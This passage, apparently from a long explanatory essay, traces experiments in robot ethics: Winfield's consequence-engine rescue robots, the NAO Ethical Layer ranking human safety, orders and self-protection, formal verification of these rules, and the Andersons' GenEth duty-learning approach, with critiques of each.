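However, starting afresh every half-second also keeps the engine's predictions accurate. A assumed that H would travel in a straight line, which was never quite true, and corrected the error by starting again from H's actual position. As A got closer, it had less of H's path left to predict, so the error shrank. A robot that stuck to its first decision could end up chasing somebody who had already turned away from the hole. A reasonable compromise would be to keep recalculating but give the rescue in progress a small bonus, just large enough to stop trivial changes from reversing the decision. The team did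 not test anything like this in 2014.

Winfield believes that these were the first experiments in which a robot faced an ethical dilemma. Their most useful result is probably the dithering, which nobody designed and which is not apparent from the if-then rule. The rule deals with a single moment, but a robot has to apply it repeatedly while everyone is moving, and a series of defensible choices can still fail to help anyone.

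### How much help the robot had

Robot A relied heavily on the laboratory. The hole was not physically there, so the team told A where it was. A located H using a commercial motion-capture system rather than its own sensors. The system tracked reflective markers on top of each robot and sent the positions over a wireless network. A laptop ran the simulator, the rest of the consequence engine, and the step that selected A's actions. The robot itself handled driving and short-range obstacle avoidance.

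The laptop is the least important of these limits. Winfield argued that the simulator was "logically" inside the robot, and because computers keep getting smaller and faster, the laptop's physical location probably doesn't matter much. The tracking system matters more. Blum and colleagues acknowledged that motion capture gave their later robot almost noise-free positions, which would be difficult to get from a camera. A robot that placed H 20 centimetres too far left might miss the rescue, or intercept somebody who would have passed the hole safely.

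The most serious limit is that the team had programmed the simulated world in advance. Winfield and colleagues said that robot A could not respond to changes in its environment. If someone had moved the hole without updating the software, A would have kept guarding the old spot. The trials therefore do not support Winfield's argument about hazards that nobody had listed, because the designers had entered the only hazard in the arena themselves.

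H was also unusually easy to rescue. It moved at a steady speed in nearly a straight line, as the simulator assumed, and it reliably turned away from anything in front of it. Real people are much harder to predict, and someone who hasn't noticed a hole in the ground may well not notice a small robot either.

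## A humanoid robot that ranked safety, orders and self-protection

After the 2014 trials, Winfield's group replaced the e-pucks with NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. Winfield (2015) explained in *Towards ethical robots* that e-pucks are not ideal for studying how people and robots interact, whereas a NAO can speak and gesture. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so Dieter Vanderelst, the project's postdoctoral researcher, rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch.

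The e-puck rescuer had nobody to obey, so its rule covered only human safety and self-protection, two of Asimov's three concerns. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) added the third, obedience, and kept Asimov's ranking. Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws because he, unlike most moral theorists, wrote specifically about how robots should treat people, though they did not think the laws were suitable for most practical robots.

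### The Ethical Layer

The NAO's ethics sat in a separate Ethical Layer, which checked what the robot's ordinary controller was about to do and could override it. The design has four modules:

- The generation module draws up a list of options. For the NAO, each option was a place to walk to: one of two tables, or one of three evenly spaced points along the path that the person seemed to be taking.
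- The prediction module works out where the robot and the person would end up under each option. It assumed that both would walk in straight lines and would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
- The evaluation module scores the predicted outcomes, and can then force the controller to take an option or forbid it.
- The interpretation module turns the scores into an explanation. A robot could tell someone, for example, that it had kept her out of room 221 because it considered the room dangerous.

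Vanderelst and Winfield did not implement the interpretation module. Researchers could inspect the software's detailed logs, but the NAO could not explain its actions to the person it had just stopped.

The generation module matters because an ordinary controller wouldn't generate a rescue as an option. A robot delivering a parcel will compare routes, but it won't consider walking into somebody's path to rescue them unless something adds that option. In the full design, the evaluation module can also trigger the generation of more options. For instance, if the robot predicts that opening a door will hit someone, the generation module could add the option of warning them first.

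Vanderelst and Winfield accepted that engineers could spread these functions through the controller, and thought that human brains probably work that way. They gave five reasons for a separate layer:

- Engineers can standardise it and fit it to many kinds of robot.
- It can act as a fail-safe, because it checks each action just before the robot carries it out.
- Engineers can verify what it does without analysing the rest of the robot.
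- They can adapt it, with different ethical settings for different jobs or users.
- It makes the robot more accountable, because it holds all the data behind its decisions and can produce a report after an accident.

The case for verification seems the strongest, since a small program is much easier to check than a whole robot. The claim that the layer is "fail-safe" is more doubtful. A conventional fail-safe puts a machine into a known safe state, usually by stopping it, but this layer can send the robot somewhere new, so an error in the layer could cause an accident. Adaptability also allows misuse, as Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* when they turned a similar robot against the person it was helping by changing one line of code.

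The layer needs a rule that scores actions by their outcomes and some way to predict those outcomes, but the rule doesn't have to be Asimov's laws. Vanderelst and Winfield gave the example of a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine, using a rule by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. If she refuses, the robot accepts her decision only when the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below set thresholds. This rule fits the design, but a health worker or a database would supply the predictions. The robot would not have to predict harm on its own, which is the hardest part of the rescue problem.

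### Scoring distance from danger

The NAO judged safety entirely by distance. If *d* is an agent's predicted final distance from the danger, in metres, its score is:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

An agent scores 0.076 at the danger, 0.5 at 25 centimetres from it, 0.924 at half a metre, and almost exactly 1 beyond a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and reported that other values gave similar results.

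The ranking comes from how the robot combines its own score with the person's. For each option, it adds the two scores only if nobody has given it an order and the person's score is above 0.75, meaning she would end up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger. Otherwise, the option's total is the person's score alone. If the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best option. If not, it does not interfere with the controller.

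Suppose nobody has given an order and the robot can stop a person only by standing on the dangerous spot itself, which leaves her half a metre from it. Otherwise, the robot can stay well clear and let her walk on.

| Option | Person's score | Robot's score | Plain sum | Total under the ranked rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the person | 0.924 (0.5 m) | 0.076 (0 m) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Let her walk on | 0.076 (0 m) | about 1 (far away) | 1.076 | 0.076 |

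A robot that used the plain sum would protect itself, because its own safety slightly outweighs the harm to her. Under the ranked rule, its own score does not count towards an option that leaves her in danger, so the second total falls to 0.076 and the robot blocks her. The ranked rule favours keeping the person safe in every case with one person and no order, because an option that leaves the person in danger can total at most 0.75 and an option that leaves them safe always totals more.

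With these constants, and with the person stopping half a metre behind the robot, the two methods disagree only if the robot has to stand within about 5 centimetres of the danger. If the robot stepped in earlier than in this example, it might stand half a metre from the danger and stop her a metre from it. The plain sum would then be 1.923, and a robot that used that sum would also make the rescue.

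Above the 0.75 threshold, the rule is no longer a strict ranking. Suppose one option leaves the person 37 centimetres from the danger and the robot far away, for a total of 1.769. Another leaves her a metre away but puts the robot at 20 centimetres, for a total of 1.377. The robot takes the first option, which keeps it safe but leaves her closer to the danger. This is defensible if 37 centimetres is safe. Without a cut-off, a robot might wreck itself to make a very safe person slightly safer. Thresholds can also help when predictions are uncertain. But the robot's choice depends on where the threshold lies, and these constants were arbitrary.

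### The four experiments

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B, one of which the team declared dangerous. A second NAO acted as the proxy human. It turned its head towards the table it was walking to, and the robot inferred its destination from its gaze. As in 2014, a motion-capture system tracked both robots. The robot could walk at about 8 centimetres per second and the proxy human at only 3, which made it easier for the robot to intercept it. The layer reassessed the robot's options about once a second.

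If an experiment included an order, the proxy human spoke it aloud. The robot listened for two sentences, "Go to location A" and "Go to location B", and took the named table as its new goal. The code was the same in all four experiments.

| Experiment | Situation | Order | Trials | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-protection | Robot's goal is B, which is dangerous; proxy human stands still | None | 5 | Went to A instead |
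| 2. Obedience | Same as experiment 1 | Go to B | 5 | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | Proxy human walks towards A, which is dangerous; robot's goal is B | None | 5 | Blocked the proxy human, then went to B |
| 4. Human safety against an order | Same as experiment 3 | Go to B | Not stated | Blocked the proxy human, then went to B |

The robot followed Asimov's ranking in each experiment, and Winfield later wrote that it "reliably" intervened in the third. Five trials are enough for a demonstration but provide little evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row.

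The experiments are also weaker tests of the ranking than they look. In the first, the proxy human was safe whatever happened, so the robot's own score counted. Table A's total score was about 2 and table B's was about 1.08, and the layer redirected the robot to A.

In the second, the order removed the robot's own score from the totals. Both tables then scored the same, so the Ethical Layer did not intervene. The robot walked into danger because its controller was following the order, just as it would have with the layer switched off.

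Vanderelst and Winfield stressed that in the third experiment, the rescue, the robot went closer to the danger than the proxy human did. But the rescue is poor evidence that the robot put the person first, because a plain sum would probably have produced the same rescue. The robot could step in at several points along the path and did not need to stand within 5 centimetres of the danger.

In the fourth, the robot could carry out both the rescue and the order. It blocked the proxy human first and then walked to B as instructed. When the team made A safe and B dangerous, the robot left the proxy human alone and went straight to B, which shows that it delayed an order only when somebody was in danger. A harder test would use an order that the robot could obey only by letting the person come to harm, such as "get out of my way". Someone is quite likely to say that to a robot blocking their path,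 but the NAO did not listen for it.

Collision avoidance stopped each robot within half a metre of the other robot or of its goal. Without intervention, the proxy human would therefore have stopped about half a metre from the dangerous table, where the robot's own formula gives it a safe score of 0.924. The robot predicted harm because its simulation left out the stop near the goal and had the proxy human walk all the way to the table. This doesn't matter in a laboratory where the danger is only a label, but the same kind of mismatch in a working robot would mean blocking people who were about to stop anyway.

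Although NAOs can talk, the robot could intervene only by blocking the way. In some later experiments, described by Winfield in 2018, it could first call out "danger!" If the proxy human answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on. This adds the shouted warning missing from the original example of the hole, and lets a person who has seen the danger avoid an unwanted rescue.

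### When the robot stops protecting itself

Under the 2016 formula, any order switches off the robot's self-protection, even an order unrelated to the danger. Suppose somebody asks a robot to fetch a glass of water, and it can reach the kitchen across a flat floor or past an open stairwell. Both routes obey the order and endanger nobody, so a robot following Asimov's laws would take the flat floor. But the formula gives both routes the same total, so the layer would not steer the robot away from the stairwell. The robot's ordinary controller might avoid it, but the layer is supposed to catch the controller's mistakes.

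The experiments could not reveal this fault because the robot was only ordered to go to A or B, so each order either sent it into danger or kept it out.

The robot also ignores its own safety when the person remains in danger under every option. If she is too far away to reach, she scores 0.076 whatever the robot does, so every option totals 0.076 and the layer does nothing. A robot already heading into danger would carry on and be wrecked without helping her. The 2014 rule handled this case correctly but lacked a tie-break when the person's outcomes differed. The NAO had a tie-break, as long as no order was in force, because it added its own score once she was safe.

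In the 2017 journal version of the paper, Winfield and Vanderelst described the same four experiments with a different formula. Obeying an order scores 1, ignoring it scores −1, and having no order scores 0. When the person is safe, the robot combines this score with its own safety score. The order carries enough weight to send the robot into danger, but if the robot can obey in two ways, it chooses the safer one. This fixes the problem with the glass of water, but it doesn't help when the person is in danger under every option, because the formula still leaves out the robot's own safety.

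The journal version also changed when the layer intervenes. The best option now had to score at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which was meant to stop the robot switching between nearly equal options. This margin resembles the small bonus for a rescue in progress that might have stopped the 2014 robot from dithering. Taken literally, the requirement would prevent the layer from acting whenever two ways of rescuing the person were about equally good, which is very unlikely to have been intended.

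The journal version also lowers the speed below which the robot treats a person as stationary, from 5 centimetres per second in the 2016 paper to half a centimetre per second. The earlier figure looks like a slip, because it is faster than the proxy human could walk, so the robot would never have considered blocking the proxy's path.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later repeated the four experiments with a robot that compared options on one concern at a time, so that it could use its own safety to break ties.

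### Two people, one total

Vanderelst and Winfield also sent two proxy humans towards two dangerous tables, one proxy walking as fast as the robot and the other more slowly. They thought a reasonable rescuer would first stop whoever was closest to danger and then try to save the other. Instead, the robot tried to save the slower one every time. In ten further trials, the team set both proxies to the same speed, but random variation made one slower, and the robot still tried to save that one.

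The robot saved the slower walker because it scored one action at a time and could not plan two rescues in a row. It added the two people's scores together and chose the single action with the highest total, which favoured the person it could stop farthest from danger. This was the right choice if the robot could not have reached the faster walker in time, but a mistake if it could have rescued both in turn.

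Adding the scores together creates a worse problem, which none of the reported trials would have exposed. The robot checks whether "the human" is safe by comparing the human score with 0.75. If that score is the sum for two people, one safe bystander is enough to pass the test. If the worked example included a bystander well away from the danger, blocking the person would total 2.000 (1 for the bystander, 0.924 for the person and 0.076 for the robot), while letting her walk on would total 2.076. The robot would count its own safety again, and because the gap is below 0.2, the layer would do nothing and she would walk into danger. Without the bystander, the robot would have blocked her.

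Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen even the preference for the slower walker. They concluded that engineers should formally verify the decision-making software, not that ethical robots were a bad idea.

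## The demand that the rule be provable

Others had concluded before Vanderelst and Winfield that engineers should formally verify a robot's ethical decisions. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, had already worked on such proofs for autonomous vehicles. In their 2015 paper with Winfield, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, they applied the method to the consequence engine. A robot with a priority rule may break its own safety constraints to help somebody, so people need to be sure that it will do so only for a good ethical reason. Laboratory trials cannot provide that assurance, because the next run may involve an untested combination of dangers.

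Bremner and colleagues made the argument more general in 2019. Engineers hold safety-critical systems to high standards of validation, preferably formal proof. They argued that a robot that could harm any value its community cares about should meet the same standard. They accepted that a robot can reason about ethics without a proof, but thought such a robot would be less useful in the real world and harder for people to accept.

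### A governor that can only refuse

The idea of a separate component that checks a robot's actions is older than the Bristol robots. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) presented a prototype for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators and holds prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It lets the robot fire only if firing breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

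A veto suits a weapon because wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing, but it cannot propose a rescue for a person about to fall into a hole. Still, anyone can read and debate an explicit list of constraints, and Dennis and Fisher wanted the same to be true of the consequence engine.

### The precedence filter

On the e-puck, the ethical scoring was part of the same Python program that steered the robot towards its destination. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote it as a separate engine in a small language they designed. A designer supplies a table of severities (they kept the 2014 scores) and a precedence list, which puts humans before robots. The engine simulates every available action, records what happens to everyone, and then filters the actions.

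Let *S*ₕ(*a*) be the total severity of action *a* for agents of type *h*. From a set of actions *A*, the filter keeps

best*ₕ*(*A*) = { *a* in *A* : *S*ₕ(*a*) ≤ *S*ₕ(*b*) for every *b* in *A* }

and the engine returns best_robot(best_human(*A*)). In other words, it keeps the actions that are best for people, and then keeps whichever of those are best for the robot.

The original if-then rule failed when the person stood safely to one side and the robot could stop, bump into them or drive into the hole. The filter handles this case correctly:

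| Action | Robot's score | Person's score | Human filter | Robot filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Bump into the person | 4 | 4 | Removes it | |
| Drive into the hole | 10 | 0 | Keeps it | Removes it |

Stopping is the only action left. The robot's controller still chooses whichever remaining action gets it closest to its destination, but it can no longer choose to wreck itself for no benefit.

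The filter also fixes two smaller problems. It never returns an empty list, because some action always has the lowest score, even if every action carries some risk to the robot. If the person is out of reach and scores 10 whatever the robot does, the human filter removes nothing and the robot filter keeps the robot out of the hole, a case the NAO's 2016 formula got wrong.

The filter adds up severity across everyone of the same type, so no person takes strict priority over another. Light collisions with three people total 12 and one person's fall counts as 10, so the engine would let the person fall to avoid the collisions. A designer could change the table. The language also permits a designer to give one individual their own type and rank that person above everyone else, though this would be hard to defend.

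### Proofs about a five-by-five grid

Model checking examines every possible run of a program, so the number of possible situations has to be finite. The model checker that the three researchers used also works only on Java programs. They therefore built a small world in Java, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people started along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

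| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its destination | Proved |
| Nobody ever falls into the hole | Not provable, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person |
| If the robot detects that a person is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person does not fall | Proved for each person |
| Probability that the first person falls | 0 |
| Probability that the second person falls | 0.71875 |

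The third result is weaker than the guarantee of rescue it resembles. If both people approach the hole at once, the robot can save only one of them, so the statement ought to fail for the other. It held because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and whenever both people were then in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. The robot had no safe path, so the statement did not require it to act. The second person fell in 23 of 32 cases without contradicting the theorem. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledged that this was an artefact, and that the outcome would have differed if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares.

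A proof about this grid also could not have revealed the e-puck's dithering. The simulated robot finishes every move in a single step, so it is never halfway to one person when the other rescue starts to look better.

### The engine without a world

The researchers got a more convincing result by removing the grid and giving the engine four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 altogether, and the model checker covered them all. It proved that if the engine selects an action it predicts will put the person in the hole, every other action would do so too. It also proved that if the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every other action would put the robot or the person in the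 hole or involve the person in a collision.

The 2014 rule fails the second of these tests, so a model checker would have exposed its missing tie-break with a counterexample. This is probably the best argument for the approach, because a reader can easily miss the gap.

### Beliefs, rules and a recorder

The 2015 proofs applied to a Java reconstruction, not the Python program that had run on the e-puck. Bremner and colleagues tried to narrow that gap with a new version of the NAO's Ethical Layer.

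The layer can still offer three places for the robot to step in, but a new planner now generates them. It does so only when every task from the robot's controller would leave the person too close to danger. The first place is the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.

They wrote the decision rules in a style of programming known as beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a stored statement about the world, which may be false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals that the program is currently pursuing. Each rule pairs a condition on the beliefs with something to do when the condition holds. The NAO's main rule looks for a task that beats every other task and makes it the current one. To compare two tasks, the robot works down a list and stops at the first difference:

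1. Which task keeps the person farther from danger?
2. If somebody has given an order, which task gets the robot closer to the place named in it?
3. Which task keeps the robot farther from danger?

This is Asimov's order. Each measure has a threshold, so two tasks that both keep the person more than 1.5 metres from danger count as equal on the first question. An optional fourth question favours a longer wait for the person at the meeting point or, if the person is already close to danger, a shorter walk for the robot.

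The layer also contains an "ethical black box", which Winfield had proposed with Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it keeps a time-stamped record, in this case of the robots' positions, the options and their scores, the robot's beliefs, and the rules it applied. Bremner and colleagues argued that sensor data alone would not be enough after an accident, because investigators need to follow how the robot got from the data to its decision. They also wanted outsiders to have access. Some partly autonomous cars already carry recorders, but the manufacturers had let only their own experts read the data.

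The recorder proved useful in the trials. The log of the rescue shows the robot comparing five tasks. Two of the meeting points kept the proxy human far enough away, and the robot chose the one less dangerous for itself. However, the simulator had misjudged walking times, and the robot came in from the side instead of standing in the path.

In another trial, the team switched on the preference for a longer wait and lowered the danger threshold to 1 metre. The robot chose a later meeting point, got there in time and blocked the path properly, but it let the proxy human come much closer to the danger. Bremner and colleagues described one representative trial of each kind, so the robot's success rate is unknown.

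### Proving Asimov's laws

They then translated the decision module automatically into a form that the model checker could examine, and proved three statements, one for each law. In plain words:

- The robot never chooses a task if another would leave the person in less danger.
- If it chooses a task that takes it farther from its ordered destination than another would, the other task would have put the person in more danger.
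- If it chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative would have put the person in more danger or taken the robot farther from its ordered destination.

"Danger" and "farther" here allow for the thresholds, so small differences above them do not count.

| Tasks to compare | Assumption | States examined | Time for each law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
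| Three | None | Not completed | Abandoned after a week |
| Three | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" mainly means that if task A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without this assumption, the checker quickly found cases in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. No task is best in such a cycle, so the robot chooses nothing. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argued informally that real distances and times cannot produce a cycle, as long as no two tasks have exactly the same value on any measure.

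The team relied on the informal argument more than they acknowledged. They considered three tasks sufficient because the planner generates three, but the robot also had two tasks from its controller, so the log of the rescue contains five. A consistent ranking has a best member however many tasks there are, so the extra two probably make no difference, but the model checker did not establish this. The team put the verification files in a public archive, so others can test it.

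### The right reasons

Bremner and colleagues wrote that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing, "but we can show its actions are taken for the right ...". The model checker supplies the decision module with every combination of beliefs and confirms that the module chooses correctly given each one. The checker does not test whether the beliefs are true, so a robot with a false belief about a hole, or about where a person is heading, can knock somebody over without violating the theorem.

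The proof also doesn't cover the robot's code for comparing distances. The checker treated the result of each comparison, such as "task 1 leaves the person safer than task 2", as another input and tried every possible value.

A model checker can't check that a formula means what the law means, so a person has to. The paper's printed definition of "better", for example, has the inequalities the wrong way round, so a task counts as better if it leaves the person nearer to the danger. The robot's code must have had them right, because the rescues worked, but the proof would have succeeded either way. The printed formula for the Third Law also swaps the robot's danger with the person's. Both errors are surely slips in writing up the work.

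Engineers can partly make up for this with a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions while the robot operates and warns the robot if one fails, since the guarantee then no longer applies.

In a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis described three things engineers can still prove about a program after the people affected have approved its rules. They can prove that it always picks the least bad option according to its ethical theory, that it respects overriding safety or legal requirements, and that it makes the expected choice in particular scenarios.

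Her example of a smart home shows why the first is not enough. The home assigns a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to people leaving the house. It follows a principle that forbids it to intend any bad consequence, even for the sake of a greater good. When a fire starts, the home will not evacuate anyone, because evacuation works by getting people to leave. The values and the principle each look reasonable, and the program applies the theory correctly, so only a check on the outcome reveals the problem.

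### Faults in the rules themselves

Much of the recent work looks for faults of this kind before anyone builds the robot. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, examined rules for a home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call for emergency support within four minutes of finding somebody on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time. Another requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Automated checks found two faults:

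- If a person on the floor refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, the robot may be unable to obey both rules.
- An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot would never call for help for the person who needs it most.

The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute and applies it only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person answers.

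The team also checked a hypothetical design against the original rule about falls. They found a sequence in which the robot detects a fall but keeps fetching ingredients for a meal and calls for help too late. A rescue rule exists to prevent this kind of harm through inaction, and the checker found it in the design without the need for a real fall.

These checks are useful only if the people who understand the ethics can take part. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps lawyers, ethicists and philosophers write such rules in nearly ordinary language and then debug them. The tool's components had already been tried in nine case studies.

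The care-robot rules state their exceptions one by one, with "unless" clauses. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, let exceptions follow from a ranking instead, which is closer to the precedence filter. Their program ranks protecting life above truthfulness and compares the available actions from the top of the ranking down. It therefore chooses a lie that saves a life without needing a specific rule for that case, and still records the lie as a violation. This keeps the rules short, but each property is either violated or not, so endangering five people counts the same as endangering one. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it cannot choose between them on ethical grounds. Drechsler and Plump thought an arbitrary tie-break would give a false impression of certainty, and would instead let a higher layer ask a human or choose on non-ethical grounds.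 When two people are walking towards a hole, a robot has no time to ask, so only the second option is practical.

Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle to applying formal rules while a robot is working. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes during rehabilitation, and demonstrates one of them on a humanoid robot, ARI. In 750 test cases with random conditions, the system selected the required action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. That delay would fit easily into the 2014 engine's half-second cycle, though the simulations would still take up most of the time. For large rule sets, the delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The test software supplied the system with a description of the situation in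 all 750 cases, so the perfect score measures how faithfully the system applied the rules, not how well a robot would recognise a patient in difficulty.

When a robot uses learned components, it matters more which parts of the system a proof covers. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a robot-arm governor that combines risk estimates from deep learning with symbolic rules and an override. Engineers can verify how the rules use a risk estimate, but this does not show that the estimate is correct.

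Proof also cannot establish that a rule is a good one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a test for this, the "ethical Turing test" that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson advocate. Testers give a machine and an ethicist the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match. The result therefore depends on which ethicists and dilemmas the testers choose. Like laboratory trials, the test covers only a sample of cases, so it could easily miss the unconscious person on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues listed as an open problem how to tell when a set of rules, with all its exceptions, is sufficient.

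## The objection that ethics does not fit into if-then rules

Some critics think that no set of rules will ever be sufficient, however carefully engineers check it. The bluntest say that ethics cannot be computed. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson replied that at least one ethical theory can be computed. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. To apply their theory, a program multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds up the results.

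The Andersons did not endorse the theory. It can conflict with justice, and it can allow one person to be sacrificed for the benefit of the majority. But it shows that a serious ethical theory can be expressed as a calculation, so critics of a priority rule need to identify a specific fault in the rule.

### Duties that conflict

A rule that ranks people above the robot does not rank them against each other. When the Bristol team sent two proxy humans towards the hole, the written rule did not determine which one to rescue. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, gave a harder example from emergency medicine, asking whether an autonomous system should prioritise an injured adult with a good chance of recovery or children whatever their condition. A designer could add a rule for that case, but Nallur worried that designers have to choose all the rules in advance, and that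 a robot will eventually meet a situation no rule covers.

The Andersons rejected Asimov's laws partly because the laws can conflict. Their alternative comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several "prima facie" duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. For example, people should keep their promises, but they should break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross left no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons proposed to derive one from cases in which ethicists already agree on the answer.

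Their program, GenEth, starts with no list of duties and builds one by questioning an ethicist. In an early paper, *GENETH* (2013), the Andersons returned to their robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the robot can either notify an overseer, such as a doctor, or leave the matter alone. The ethicist entered three cases:

1. Missing the dose would harm the patient, and the ethicist says that the robot should notify. The program infers a duty to minimise harm. Notifying scores +1 on this duty and not notifying scores −1.
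2. The dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says that the robot should not notify. The benefit counts in favour of notifying, so nothing entered so far explains the answer. The program asks what else is at stake, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.
3. The dose would remove debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist says that the robot should notify. The scores match those of the second case but the answer is the opposite, so the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by giving a large benefit a score of 2 instead of 1.

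In the finished table, each pair shows the score for notifying and then the score for not notifying.

| What the dose would do | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +1 / −1 | Not involved | −1 / +1 | Notify |
| Give a small benefit | Not involved | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Do not notify |
| Give a large benefit | Not involved | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Notify |

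A learning algorithm then looks for a general principle that fits every case. It starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other, and narrows it until only the ethicist's answers qualify. The result is equivalent to the rule the Andersons had already programmed into a NAO: the robot should challenge a refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would deprive the patient of a large benefit.

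No strict ranking of benefit and autonomy could reproduce the second and third answers. A robot that ranked benefit first would notify in both cases, and one that ranked autonomy first would notify in neither. Fixed weights could reproduce these three answers, but *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) reports an earlier proof that weights cannot capture all the relationships between duties.

The robot's own upkeep is another duty in this scheme. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a simulated version that chooses among six actions using eight ethical features, one of which, "readiness", mainly concerns the robot's battery. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports on both a simulated and a physical robot. If the ethicists' cases supported this, such a robot could let its own condition outweigh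 a small benefit to a person, which a priority rule never allows.

#### How good are the learned principles?

The Andersons tested GenEth with their ethical Turing test, in which five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered reminders to take medicine, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

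This was a fairly easy test. About 60% of the questions were cases that the Andersons had used to train the program, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%. That is still high and supports the Andersons' claim that ethicists agree about many ordinary cases.

The principles themselves are less reassuring. For assisted driving, the Andersons entered six cases in which a car might take control from its driver. Under the principle learned from these cases, one action is preferable to another if any one of five conditions holds. Two of these are that the action does better at staying in the lane and that it does better at preventing imminent harm to people.

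Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. If the car takes control, it will stay in the lane and hit the child. The condition about lanes favours taking control, and the condition about harm favours leaving the driver alone, so the principle, read literally, ranks each action above the other. The Andersons acknowledged that six cases were too few to cover everything, and entering this one would force the program to revise the principle. But somebody has to think of the case first, and Nallur raised the same difficulty about hand-written rules.

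#### The reply on behalf of Asimov

Vanderelst and Winfield did not regard the Andersons' duties as a fundamental advance. As they understood the proposal, it avoids conflicts by changing the order of the duties from case to case. They replied that an engineer could do the same with Asimov's laws, and that the Andersons' duties apply to a narrower field.

They were right about the method, since GenEth would accept harm, obedience and the robot's own safety as readily as it accepts harm, benefit and autonomy. But the result would not be Asimov's laws, because it would lack their fixed order. Ethicists who considered Speedy's errand in the toxic gas, for instance, would probably tell the robot to turn back, although the Second Law outranks the Third. The Andersons would presumably be content to give up the ranking, since a published discussion with them (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues) describes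 their aim as ethical agents that do not depend on "preloaded hierarchical laws".

Much less would change for a rule that only ranks people above the robot. Experts would rarely put a machine's safety before a person's, perhaps only when the choice is between a scratch on someone's arm and the loss of an expensive robot. The rule could handle most of those cases by ignoring injuries below a set threshold.

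However, learning from experts does not help much when two people are in danger. The Andersons held that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree, but a robot near a hole cannot abstain, because standing still lets both people fall. It could toss a coin to choose between two similar people. If one is a child and the other an adult, the rule does not specify whom to save, but people have not settled that question either, so it seems unfair to blame the if-then format.

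### Measuring harm

Anyone who writes a rule to minimise harm has to define harm. In Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a telepathic robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, and they suffer more when they learn the truth. The Bristol roboticists avoided this difficulty by choosing the danger scores themselves.

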